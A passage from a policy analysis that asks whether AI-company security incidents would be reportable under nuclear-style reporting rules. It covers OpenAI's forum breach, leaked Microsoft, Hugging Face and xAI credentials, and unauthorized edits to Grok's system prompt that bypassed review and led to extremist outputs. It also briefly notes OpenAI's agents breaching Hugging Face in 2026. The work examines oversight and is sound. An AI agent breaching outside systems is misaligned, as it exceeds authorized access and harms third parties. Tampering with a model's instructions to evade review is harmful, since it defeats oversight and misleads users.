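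OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns, but that "this did not lead to his separation". *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the company also disagreed with his "characterizations of our security". *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) gives a third version, citing a report in The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

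The dates do not quite fit either. The Times treated the incident in the interview as the forum breach. But Aschenbrenner said he left just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares become theirs, usually after a year. If his cliff came after a year, he joined in about April 2023 or later, which leaves little time for him to have written a memo weeks before a breach that executives announced that April. His cliff may have been longer than a year, or he may have been describing a second incident. A dated report to a regulator would have settled the question.

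### Under the barrier rule

OpenAI relied on two safeguards: controls on who could enter the forum, and separation between the forum and the systems that held the models. The entry controls failed completely, at least against this intruder, but the separation held if the two sources are right. The best evidence that OpenAI relied on the separation is that it defended its silence partly by pointing to what the intruder had not reached.

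The forum is hard to describe as a principal safety barrier. The danger in a reactor comes from the fuel, and a thief who copies the plant's drawings does not release any radioactive material. The comparison fits AI less well, because someone who knows how a model was built may be able to build another. Aschenbrenner's memo grouped algorithmic secrets with model weights for this reason.

But there was little sign in 2023 that OpenAI's designs were dangerous in themselves. The Times noted that Meta was giving away its own designs, and that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. When asked in 2024 whether the theft of her company's latest technology could do great harm to society, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said "No, probably not", though she said it might speed something up for a bad actor later.

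The breach would therefore not be reportable under the barrier rule if the systems holding the models were untouched. OpenAI would have made that judgement itself. Because the deadline can be delayed until a licensee has done its own evaluation, the company could have investigated the breach, decided that it was not serious, and never reported it.

### Under the rule on cyber attacks

The cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.77, is stricter, although its shorter deadlines probably do not apply. The breach did no known harm to a protected function, so the one-hour deadline does not apply. The four-hour deadline covers near misses, but the NRC's staff guide, *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023), excludes attacks that reach only a less protected network and do not exploit any critical equipment. The breach falls within that exclusion if the forum was properly separate from the models.

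The remaining class is the eight-hour one. The current text, in eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications*, covers behaviour that "may indicate intelligence gathering or pre-operational planning" for a cyber attack on protected systems. An intruder who reads staff discussions could learn which systems hold the newest models, who runs them and what the internal tools are called. Any of this would help with a later attack, even if the discussions contained no passwords.

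The guide has examples for and against requiring a report. A licensee should call within eight hours if an unknown party takes data from a less protected network and has also secretly installed malicious software there. In OpenAI's case, an unknown party took data from such a network, but nobody outside the company knows whether malicious software was installed. But the guide makes reporting voluntary for an event on a plant's corporate or business network if protected functions are unaffected, and a staff forum looks a lot like part of a business network.

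The deciding factor is how little OpenAI can have known at the start. The word "may" sets a low threshold, and a company that has just found an intruder reading about its newest technology can rarely rule out that the intruder is preparing something worse. NRC staff encourage licensees to call on time and retract the notice later if necessary, rather than wait for more facts. They do let a licensee evaluate an unclear case before reporting it when the case involves a degraded barrier.

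OpenAI would probably have had to call within eight hours, and might well have retracted the notice afterwards. The case is weaker than the one for Llama, because a voluntary notice would have been enough if the posts were purely about research ideas and OpenAI could show this quickly. The call would have been due in April 2023 at the latest, since executives knew of the breach by the time of the staff meeting. The public did not learn of it for at least another 14 months. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI acknowledged its agents' breach of Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face announced it, according to the Office of Representative Casar's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI*.

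### Who judges the intruder

OpenAI had formed a view of who the intruder was, and for that reason it did not go to the FBI. Under the nuclear rule, that view would not have excused a late call. The NRC guide tells licensees to report the event itself and to leave the "suspected motivation of any participants" for later.

One company sees only its own part of an attack, but the NRC forwards notices to the Department of Homeland Security, law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which can compare events at separate sites. Before 2015, plants reported cyber events voluntarily. When the NRC made reporting compulsory, it explained in the Federal Register (2015) that under a voluntary system it might hear of some events late or not at all, and that an attacker could attack many targets at once. If the same person had entered the forums of three AI companies in 2023, each company might have seen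 a lone individual and not disclosed the breach.

Even a private individual with no government ties could sell what they stole to a government. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that mercenaries as well as state-backed groups were targeting AI companies. OpenAI may still have been right, since it had evidence that outsiders lacked, but it has not publicly explained how it identified the intruder or ruled out a buyer.

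The intruder's identity matters for one part of the rule, the four-hour deadline for insider attacks, which covers contractors and vendors as well as employees, regardless of the attack's effect. The word "hacker" suggests an outsider, but the published description would also fit a disgruntled contractor. If the intruder had legitimate access to protected systems, the 60-day written report would have been due by the end of June 2023, about a year before the Times article.

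Under the rule, telling the FBI about a cyber event can itself require a company to call the NRC, which gives companies a small reason to stay silent.

### What a report would have revealed

A licensee does not have to follow an eight-hour call with a written report. The caller should be ready to describe, as far as the licensee knows, which systems the attack affected, how the licensee noticed it, how and why it happened, and what the licensee has done about it. The licensee must call again if it learns anything significant. Under these rules, the regulator would have learned less about the breach than it would about a corroded reactor vessel, but much more than the public did.

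| Subject | What OpenAI or the two sources have said | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The way in | There was an "underlying security issue" | Whether it was a stolen password, a software flaw or something else |
| Length of access | The breach was in early 2023, and staff heard in April | When the intruder got in, when OpenAI noticed, and how long access lasted |
| What the intruder read | Discussions with details of the technology's design | How many posts, and whether any contained passwords or described the defences around the models |
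| The intruder | A private individual without government ties | How OpenAI identified the person, what the motive was, and where the information went |
| What stayed safe | The systems that house and build the AI; source code repositories; customer and partner data | How OpenAI checked, and whether its records were complete enough to show it |
| The repair | OpenAI fixed the issue | What it changed, when, and whether other systems had the same weakness |

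A full written report would have added a timeline, the completion dates of the repairs and any earlier similar events.

SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* called the breach "relatively insignificant", assuming it was no worse than OpenAI had told its employees. The assumption may be correct, but it relies on both the company's candour and its records. A regulator could have asked to see the evidence while it was fresh.

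As with Llama, senators instead asked questions after reading the news. They asked how the company identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats, among other matters, in the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), dated 22 July. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* gives 13 August as the deadline for answers, about 16 months after the staff meeting.

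### The ChatGPT data exposure of March 2023

OpenAI could explain a failure promptly when it affected customers. On Monday 20 March 2023, at most several weeks before the staff meeting, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and published its account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, later that week.

ChatGPT kept user information in a temporary store for quick retrieval. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, one user's data could stay behind in a connection and go to the next person who used it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI changed its server, which caused a spike in cancellations. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related information belonging to 1.2 per cent of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. This could include names, email and payment addresses, card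 expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers.

The account covers much of what a licensee event report must contain. It gives the cause, times, consequences and corrective actions, which included new checks that data belonged to the person requesting it. OpenAI acknowledged that a few emails might have gone to the wrong people before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any. It contacted the affected users and apologised.

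The two events had different causes, and a software fault is easier to discuss than an intrusion. But OpenAI's different treatment of them fits the reason its executives gave for not disclosing the forum breach, which was that it involved no customer or partner data. That test is sensible for protecting customers, who may need to watch their bank statements, but it has little to do with whether someone is learning how to steal a model.

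The public account did not satisfy every regulator. In July 2023 South Korea's privacy commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, only for failing to report the exposure within 24 hours of learning of it. Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that 687 Korean users were affected and that the commission found no negligence in OpenAI's protective measures.

Italy's data protection authority took a similar view in late 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) attributes €320,000 of the fine to OpenAI's failure to notify the authority of a breach affecting 440 Italian users. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges held that the case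 belonged to the Irish authority and did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the breach.

### Would disclosure have helped attackers?

A company has a good reason not to publicise a security flaw, because even after a repair, a detailed account can show other intruders where to look and what is worth stealing. United Nations University's *The Hidden Threat to AI* describes the choice as a "delicate balance" between transparency and security. According to the two sources, OpenAI's executives did not cite the risk of helping other intruders, but it is a stronger reason for not disclosing the breach than the absence of customer data.

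That argument applies to publishing details, not to telling a regulator. The nuclear rule provides secure channels for sensitive calls, and the NRC can withhold details from the public while still warning other plants. An AI regulator could similarly have told OpenAI's competitors to check for a particular weakness without publicly revealing that OpenAI had it.

Confidential reporting also carries risks, because a regulator that collects reports of every leading AI company's weaknesses becomes a target for the same spies. The companies would have to trust the regulator's security as well as their own. They could reduce the risk by leaving technical details out of the first call and handing them over in person.

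Confidential reporting would also leave some critics unsatisfied. In *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that if a lone hacker could get in, better-funded states probably could too, and called on Congress to require prompt public disclosure of breaches. A confidential call in April 2023 would have let someone outside OpenAI question the company's view of the intruder while there was still time to investigate, but it would not have informed the public.

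## Microsoft's exposed storage token and other leaked credentials

For almost three years, a link in one of Microsoft's public code repositories gave strangers full control of a store of company files. Microsoft disabled it in June 2023, two days after a warning from the cloud security firm Wiz, and neither company has reported that anyone misused it. The only known event is that a safeguard had stopped working, as with the corroded reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. The Llama and OpenAI cases went further, because somebody copied Llama's weights and somebody read OpenAI's forum.

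### How the link worked

Microsoft rents out file storage through its cloud service, Azure. Each storage account holds files in containers, which are like folders, and a secret account key controls the whole account. To share files without handing over the key, an owner can create a link that ends in an access token, which Azure calls a shared access signature. The token lists what the link allows, followed by a code computed from those terms and the account key. Nobody can loosen the terms without the key, because the code would no longer match.

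The owner can grant access to one file, one container or the whole account. The permissions range from read-only to full control, which includes changing and deleting files. The owner also sets the expiry date, which can be an hour or thousands of years away.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the owner's computer creates this type of token and Azure keeps no record of it. Administrators therefore cannot list the existing tokens, and an account that is open to the world still looks private. To cancel one token, the owner has to replace the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with that key.

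### Three years in public

The link appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, in a repository where Microsoft's AI researchers offered image-recognition models, with instructions to use it to download them. But the link gave full control over the whole storage account. Its only real limit was its expiry date, 5 October 2021. On 6 October someone renewed it until 2051, presumably because the downloads had stopped working, and nobody used the renewal to review the link's scope and permissions.

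Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft disabled it on 24 June and finished investigating the possible effects on 16 August. Both companies published accounts of the incident on 18 September.

According to Wiz, the link exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said the backups belonged to two former employees and included their messages to colleagues. It said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

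Both accounts can be true, because the passwords may have been out of date or useless without a second proof of identity. But Microsoft did not mention the passwords, so it did not explain why they were harmless. It also did not say when the two employees had left.

It also did not mention that strangers could have changed the models. The models came in a file format that can contain program code, which runs when a user opens the file. An attacker could have swapped a model for a malicious copy, and anyone who downloaded it from Microsoft and opened it would have run the attacker's code. Shir Tamari of Wiz told TechTarget that the link "could have been discovered and exploited by practically anyone".

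The lack of known misuse is not very reassuring, because Azure does not log the use of such links unless the owner turns logging on for that account. By default, it keeps summary figures for only 93 days. Unless the researchers had turned logging on, Microsoft could not have seen who used the link during most of the three years. It could still have compared the published models with clean copies, but it has not said whether it did.

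### Reading the files and changing them

Microsoft relied on its storage account to keep the backups secret and keep strangers from altering the models. The evidence is Microsoft's conduct, not a published policy. The company had set the account to private and sent the public there for models. Both protections had failed completely for anyone with the link.

If the link had only let people read the files, an internal record would probably have been enough. The cyber rule requires a call only about attacks and preparations for them, and Wiz was not attacking anyone. The backups were mostly office material, like the posts on OpenAI's forum, but OpenAI would have had to call because it had a real intruder. An internal record would not have been enough for Microsoft if any of the passwords opened systems that held valuable models, but its statement implies that none did.

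The power to change the models is more serious, because no other known protection would have stopped a stranger with the link from using them to attack the computers of people who trusted Microsoft. WinGet, Microsoft's tool for installing programs, compares each download with a separately published fingerprint and warns the user if they do not match. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft described a similar check for the models.

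One objection is that this was an ordinary software security problem. The models recognised images and would have been dangerous only if an attacker had altered them. Nobody has published how many people downloaded them, and the number may have been small. On this view, a regulator concerned with AI has no more reason to hear about the link than about any other unsafe download.

But a company that publishes models for others to run is in some ways a supplier, and a separate nuclear regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, requires suppliers to report dangerous defects in the parts they sell. When Wiz sent its warning, Microsoft could not yet have known whether someone had already altered a model. If someone had, the people who needed to know were outside the company, and an entry in Microsoft's files would not have reached them.

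The clause on safety functions fits best, because Microsoft had lost control over what people downloaded under its name, and the link still worked when Wiz reported it. Microsoft would have had to call within eight hours and follow up in writing. An internal record would be enough if Microsoft could show that it had regularly checked the models against clean copies, since those checks would count as a working duplicate safeguard. It would also be enough for a reader who thinks only dangers specific to AI should count.

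### When the clock starts

Microsoft discovered the problem no later than 22 June 2023, when Wiz sent its report. Under the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, hearing about a problem from the NRC's own inspectors does not excuse a licensee from reporting it, though some licensees have assumed it does. A company could therefore hardly argue that a warning from outsiders removed its duty to report. Microsoft's call would have been due by 23 June at the latest, and its written report by 21 August, four weeks before the public learned of the link.

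The reporting clock may have started earlier. Microsoft regularly rescans the full history of its public repositories for exposed credentials, and its scanner had already found this link, but the finding was wrongly dismissed as a false alarm. Microsoft disclosed the error itself but did not say when it happened or whether a person or a program made it.

The NRC's guidance can be read two ways in such a case. If a technician sees a problem and an engineer reviews it only later, the discovery date is the day the technician saw it. But when a fault is unclear, the reporting period may not start until the licensee has evaluated it, so a company that evaluates a real fault and wrongly dismisses it may never have "discovered" it. The NRC has tried to close this gap for a related duty, to report information with significant implications for safety. It warned that a licensee "cannot evade the rule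 by never 'finding' information to be significant", and said that efforts to evaluate the information can show that the licensee took it seriously.

An honest mistake probably should not start the reporting clock, because then every false alarm would carry a legal risk. But the written report would have had to include an explanation of the mistake and how long the warning went unheeded, which is still unknown.

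### Faults that nobody has found

Nuclear plants can't report faults they don't know about, so they test standby equipment on a fixed schedule as part of their effort to find them. When a test finds a fault, the licensee must decide when it began, because the technical specifications limit how long equipment may be out of order. If the test was on time, the licensee may assume the fault is new unless firm evidence shows otherwise. If the test was late, the licensee must assume the fault began when the test was due, so it gains nothing by delaying the test.

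In one of the NRC's examples, a routine test showed that workers had assembled a standby component incorrectly 30 days earlier. The plant was allowed to run without the component for only seven days, so the licensee had to report the fault even though it had only just discovered it.

GitHub's records are equally firm evidence because they show the day Microsoft's link was published. But there was no limit to compare with the three years of exposure. In its September statement, Microsoft recommended that such links last an hour or less, but this was advice to Azure users and does not suit a permanent download page. Microsoft's scanner was a test of sorts, and it worked. The failure came afterwards, much as staff at Davis-Besse had seen the acid deposits without finding the cavity beneath them.

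The nuclear rules' three-year limit exempts some old faults from reporting. Commenters wanted the telephone notices to also exclude events that were already over, because the notices exist to help the agency respond to events in progress. The NRC agreed only for the clause on safety functions. Microsoft's link fell within the three-year limit by four weeks. If the link had expired permanently in October 2021 and Wiz had discovered in 2025 that the backups had been exposed, Microsoft would have had nothing to report, even if someone had copied everything.

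### Other leaks of the same kind

In 2023 Trend Micro, another security firm, found two more Microsoft links with excessive permissions, both to installers for PC Manager, a Microsoft tool for maintaining Windows computers. Both links let strangers change and delete files. One had been public in the WinGet repository since November 2022. WinGet's fingerprint check would have warned users about an altered installer. The other link served the program's official website, and Trend Micro described no such check there.

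The first installer's file name contains the date 18 September 2023, the day Microsoft announced that its scanner now caught "all over-provisioned SAS tokens", meaning links like these. If Microsoft built the installer on that date, either the scanner missed the link or nobody had yet acted on the warning.

Two months later, Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported that Lasso Security had searched GitHub and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for strings in the format of Hugging Face tokens. Lasso then used a standard Hugging Face query to check whether each token worked and what it allowed. It found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. 655 of the tokens could change files, including 77 that could do so in an organisation's account.

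Lasso could have altered Meta's Llama 2 and two other widely used models, Bloom and Pythia. Its researchers proved this by creating a model page named "test" in Meta's account. They also had write access to 14 popular datasets and could have copied more than 10,000 private models. Meta would have had to report this by phone within eight hours, by the same reasoning applied to Microsoft's link. The case for reporting is stronger than it was for Microsoft, because these organisations' models had millions of downloads.

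The keys that leaked from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were less powerful. In March 2025 a member of its technical staff published a key on GitHub that let anyone send questions to xAI's models. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site, reported that the key worked for at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them apparently trained on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. Questions to such a model might draw out confidential information. The published accounts don't show that the key let anyone copy or change a model, although a GitGuardian executive suggested that an attacker might be able to alter one.

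In July an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) published a second key, which worked for at least 52 models, including one that was only four days old. In its report on this leak, KrebsOnSecurity described the person behind the first leak as a DOGE employee too, which does not match its earlier article. The discrepancy affects what can be said about the cause of the first leak, because xAI can train its own staff but has less control over people at a government agency.

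| Credential | Could it change files? | Time in public | Time to revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | Yes, in the whole account | July 2020 to June 2023 | Two days after Wiz's warning |
| PC Manager links | Yes, in one container each | At least ten months for the WinGet link; unknown for the other | Not published |
| Hugging Face tokens | 655 of 1,681 could | Unknown | Same day for many |
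| First xAI key | No sign of it | About two months | Two months after an email to the employee; within a day of one to xAI |
| Second xAI key | No sign of it | From 13 July 2025 | Still working on 14 July |

The first xAI key is the clearest example of a warning that did not reach the right people. GitGuardian, which scans public code for leaked credentials, sent the employee an automatic email on 2 March. Under the NRC's example of the technician, xAI would have discovered the leak as soon as the employee read the email, but nobody has said whether the employee did. On 30 April GitGuardian spent several hours looking for a security contact and then wrote to the company's safety address. xAI replied 12 hours later, asking GitGuardian to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. If the fault had required a call within eight hours, the deadline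 could have passed before xAI first replied.

As far as is known, an internal record within 24 hours would have been enough for either xAI key. xAI may have restricted access to its private models to protect business secrets, and there is no public evidence that it relied on this restriction for safety.

### What a series of reports would have shown

These leaks have much the same cause. Someone creates a credential that is more powerful or lasts longer than the task requires and publishes code that contains it, and the company has no reliable way to notice. Microsoft had three such cases in about six months, counting the leaked token that Lasso used to download one of Microsoft's private models. A written report on PC Manager would have had to list the AI researchers' link as an earlier similar event. The two Microsoft storage leaks might also meet the rule on a single cause that affects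 different systems.

Security firms had already disclosed all these leaks, which they have a commercial reason to do because they sell tools for finding credentials. Reports from the companies responsible for the leaks would mainly have added what only those companies knew. Microsoft could have said how many other dangerous links its improved scanner found. xAI, which did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions, could have explained why the first key stayed valid for two months and what it changed before the second one leaked.

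A low threshold would bury such information. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub code in 2025, of which 1,275,105, or about 3,500 a day, were for AI services. Most did not belong to leading AI developers, but those companies leak credentials too. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, examined 50 leading private AI companies, excluding the few with no GitHub presence, and found verified leaks at 65 per cent.

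If the threshold were raised so that companies had to report only tokens that could change an organisation's files, the number of reportable tokens in Lasso's findings would fall from 1,681 to 77, a cut of 95 per cent. Nuclear operators objected in 1999 that they would have to screen every broken component, but a company can screen tokens automatically, as Lasso did. However, a threshold based only on write access would miss theft. One token that Wiz found gave access to about 1,000 private models at a single company. A better rule would require a call when a leaked credential lets strangers either alter models that others use or copy the company's unreleased models.

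For the rest, the duty to keep an internal record may do more good than a call to a regulator, because a nuclear plant must track each recorded problem until it is fixed. Many owners of leaked credentials never fix the problem, and when GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. But a company can only record warnings it receives, and almost half of those Wiz sent to AI companies in 2025 either failed to arrive or got no answer.

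## Unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions, 2025

In 2025, the year two of its keys leaked, xAI twice found that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. After the second change, in May, the company admitted that the person had bypassed its review process, and it promised three corrections. Less than two months later, a faulty update led Grok to post praise of Hitler. Nobody stole anything in these episodes, and the case for reporting them depends on whether control over a chatbot's instructions counts as a safeguard.

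### Why one edit matters

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes it as hidden text that comes before every conversation a consumer has with the model. Retraining a model leaves time for tests, but changing the prompt only requires editing text, and the new wording then affects every answer at once.

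A sensible company therefore has a second person read each change before it goes live. This administrative control works only if people follow the procedure or the software forces them to. xAI could at least undo a bad prompt edit quickly, whereas Meta could not recall Llama's model weights.

### February: an edit without asking

Users found the first change in late February 2025, days after xAI released its Grok 3 model. The change added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, users could see the line in a setting that displayed the model's reasoning.

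Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, responded on 23 February on X, Musk's social network. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reported his explanation that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, believing it would help. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk was not involved, that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that, in his view, "the system is working as it should".

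Babuschkin was right that openness had helped. xAI let users read Grok's prompt, and they caught the line, though only after it had gone live. He also wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him first, which suggests that one person could change the live chatbot's instructions alone.

### 14 May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, referring to the widely disputed claim that white farmers in South Africa are victims of a genocide. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) quotes an exchange in which a user asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly and then turned to South Africa. It did the same when people asked about a wrestling match,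 a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, that many were deleted, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company posted a statement late on Thursday 15 May, which VentureBeat printed in full. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies. It also admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

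xAI promised to:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change
- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- set up a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed

In a reply on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that this might have been a side effect of the same edit, but noted that xAI had not clarified whether it was.

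### July: a faulty update

xAI itself changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend. The new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. On Tuesday 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

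xAI apologised late that Friday. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes its explanation that the root cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot, separate from the language model, which had been active for 16 hours. The update had introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code that was no longer supposed to be in use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's claim that this code made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI said it had removed the code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the bot's new prompt, according to LatestLY.

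xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorized, so on the known facts nobody bypassed the review a third time. The episode still bears on whether the May corrections worked. If the update went through review, the reviewers missed the problem. If it did not, the new checks had a gap, perhaps because they covered the prompt but not the code that added text to it. The monitoring team had up to 16 hours to catch the fault, though the worst replies may have come late in that period.

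The evidence on xAI's promise to publish every change is firmer. xAI partly blamed an instruction telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text never appeared in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. The public therefore could not review it.

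| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A line telling Grok to ignore certain sources on Musk and Trump | A line directing a specific response on a political topic | Code that affected what Grok received |
| xAI's description | An employee acted without asking | Unauthorized; review circumvented | A faulty update |
| Known duration | Not stated | Replies stopped within hours | 16 hours |
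| Correction | Reversed the line | Reversed the change; made three promises | Removed the code; restructured the system |

### Was the bypassed review reportable?

xAI said that in May it had a review process and a policy that the edit broke. This conduct is evidence that xAI relied on the prompt for safety. Written evidence came later, in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (xAI, 2025), last updated on 30 December. The framework lists system prompts as a safeguard alongside safety training and filters, and describes them as high-priority instructions that enforce the company's basic policy on refusing dangerous requests.

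The review failed completely for this edit, because the change went live. Grok's training and any filters would still have made it harder for a user to get help with a weapon, but they did not stop the edit from reaching every user. Users' complaints were useful only after that. xAI probably knew on 14 May, because the replies stopped that day.

This could be read as a paperwork failure, because a missing approval is close to the purely administrative breaches that the nuclear rules exempt. Grok became misleading and tiresome, but there is no sign that it became more willing to help with anything dangerous. On that reading, xAI would have had to record the weakness internally within 24 hours and fix it, but would not have had to call anyone.

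The other reading treats the controls over Grok's prompt as a protected system, so the cyber rule's four-hour deadline for reporting insider attacks would apply. An insider who could add a line about South Africa to the prompt could presumably also have deleted its instructions to refuse dangerous requests. As with OpenAI's intruder, being unsure of the person's motive would not have excused a late call.

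The cyber reading is stronger for May. xAI said the review was "circumvented", a word that does not describe an employee forgetting to get a signature. Under this reading, the company would have had to call within four hours of discovering the edit and send a written report by about 13 July. This verdict is less certain than the one on Llama because it assumes that the prompt served a real safety function in May 2025. A reader who doubts that could conclude that an internal record would have been enough.

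The February edit is a weaker case. The employee meant to help, and Babuschkin did not mention any review that the employee had evaded, so it is hard to call the edit an attack. Instead, xAI had discovered a weakness in its controls, which let one person rewrite the instructions of a live product. An internal record would have been enough, unless the same access also let that person switch off protections against dangerous requests. In that case, a safety function would have been at risk, and xAI would have had to file a written report.

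### Was the offensive output reportable?

The replies themselves are a separate matter, because the nuclear rules exist to protect people from radiation. If a plant's loudspeakers broadcast racist abuse, it would be a scandal, but no safety barrier would be degraded. Grok's posts could mislead people and encourage hatred, and AFP noted that many X users were turning to Grok to check facts. But xAI's framework addresses different harms. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and it borrows California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator that collected reports of offensive answers would also be judging political speech, which many people would not want a safety agency to do.

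The argument for reporting is that the output was a symptom of a weakness, much as a small coolant leak may harm nobody and still reveal a serious crack. By xAI's account, ordinary posts on X could lead Grok to make extremist statements in July. Someone who wrote posts for that purpose might have steered it further, and xAI says in its framework that it tests its models against this kind of hijacking. The duty to report puzzling behaviour during an event might also have applied, because for at least part of 8 July xAI may not have known why Grok was behaving that way.

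The symptom argument justifies reporting the fault, but not every offensive reply. If xAI had found that Grok posted abuse because of something in its training data, with all the controls working as designed, the nuclear rules would not call for a report. In July, though, a control failed. xAI had promised in May that the public could review every prompt change, but Grok then received an instruction that no outsider had seen. That breached a limit the company had set for itself, which suggests that a written report was required by about 6 September. xAI could reply that publishing prompts is an administrative matter, and this objection has enough merit to make July the hardest of the three cases to decide.

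### What a report after February would have required

If xAI had been required to file a written report on the February edit, the report would have been due by 24 April 2025, 20 days before the May edit.

Babuschkin publicly attributed the change to the employee's background. A licensee event report has to explain how the failure happened, so xAI would have had to say what access the employee had, whether anyone was supposed to approve the change, and why nothing stopped it. His explanation also leaves open whether the review process that xAI mentioned in May already existed in February. Either the February change had already bypassed that process, or xAI introduced it after February and it failed within three months.

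xAI would also have had to describe its corrective actions, including steps to make a repeat less likely. Reversing the line would not meet that requirement, because it does not change who can edit the prompt. xAI would have had to list any other unapproved edits it knew of as earlier similar events. A regulator might also have asked about the previous week, when Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty and xAI hurriedly patched it. Nolan's article does not explain how xAI made that fix or who checked it.

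The best reason to think such a report could have prevented the May edit is that the remedy was simple and well known. Software can block a change from going live until a second person approves it, and xAI promised a similar check in May. If xAI had made that promise in April and kept it, an employee acting alone would have found it much harder to change the instructions.

But a company required to report an incident may still misdiagnose its cause. xAI could have reported that the cause was an employee's unfamiliarity with the company and that it had spoken to the employee. The NRC can ask for more information, but the reply might well have arrived after 14 May. Restricting edits to the prompt would also do little against someone with the authority to have the restriction lifted, and nobody outside xAI knows how senior the person was. A report would probably have made the May edit less likely,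 but it is impossible to say by how much.

xAI's May statement did not mention the February incident. Under nuclear reporting rules, a written report on the May incident would have had to list it, and a report on the July incident would have had to consider both. Recurrence is some of the best evidence that a correction has failed, and it is easy to overlook without an official record. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment by a non-profit that works on AI risk, even misdates the February edit to 2024.

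### What xAI has not explained

VentureBeat observed in May that xAI had given no names and no technical detail about what had changed or how it had passed the approval process. As far as is known, xAI has still not disclosed:

- who made the May edit, or what position and access that person had
- how the person got around the review
- the exact wording of the edit, and when xAI removed it
- whether its own systems or its users raised the alarm
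- who deleted Grok's replies, and how many people had seen them
- whether the edit caused the reply about the Holocaust

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

Grok's own answers to some of these questions are poor evidence. It told one user that xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide", but told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to do so. It also blamed "some rogue employee". A chatbot can repeat its prompt but cannot identify who wrote it, and by then Grok had access to news reports and other people's guesses on X.

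The silence left room for speculation about Musk. The day before the edit, he had shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa each represented a murdered white farmer, and Grok had told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* guessed that Musk was behind the change, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted on their own to please him. A report could have settled this without publishing a name, by stating the role of the person who made the edit and whether anyone had told them to make it.

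### Did xAI keep its promises?

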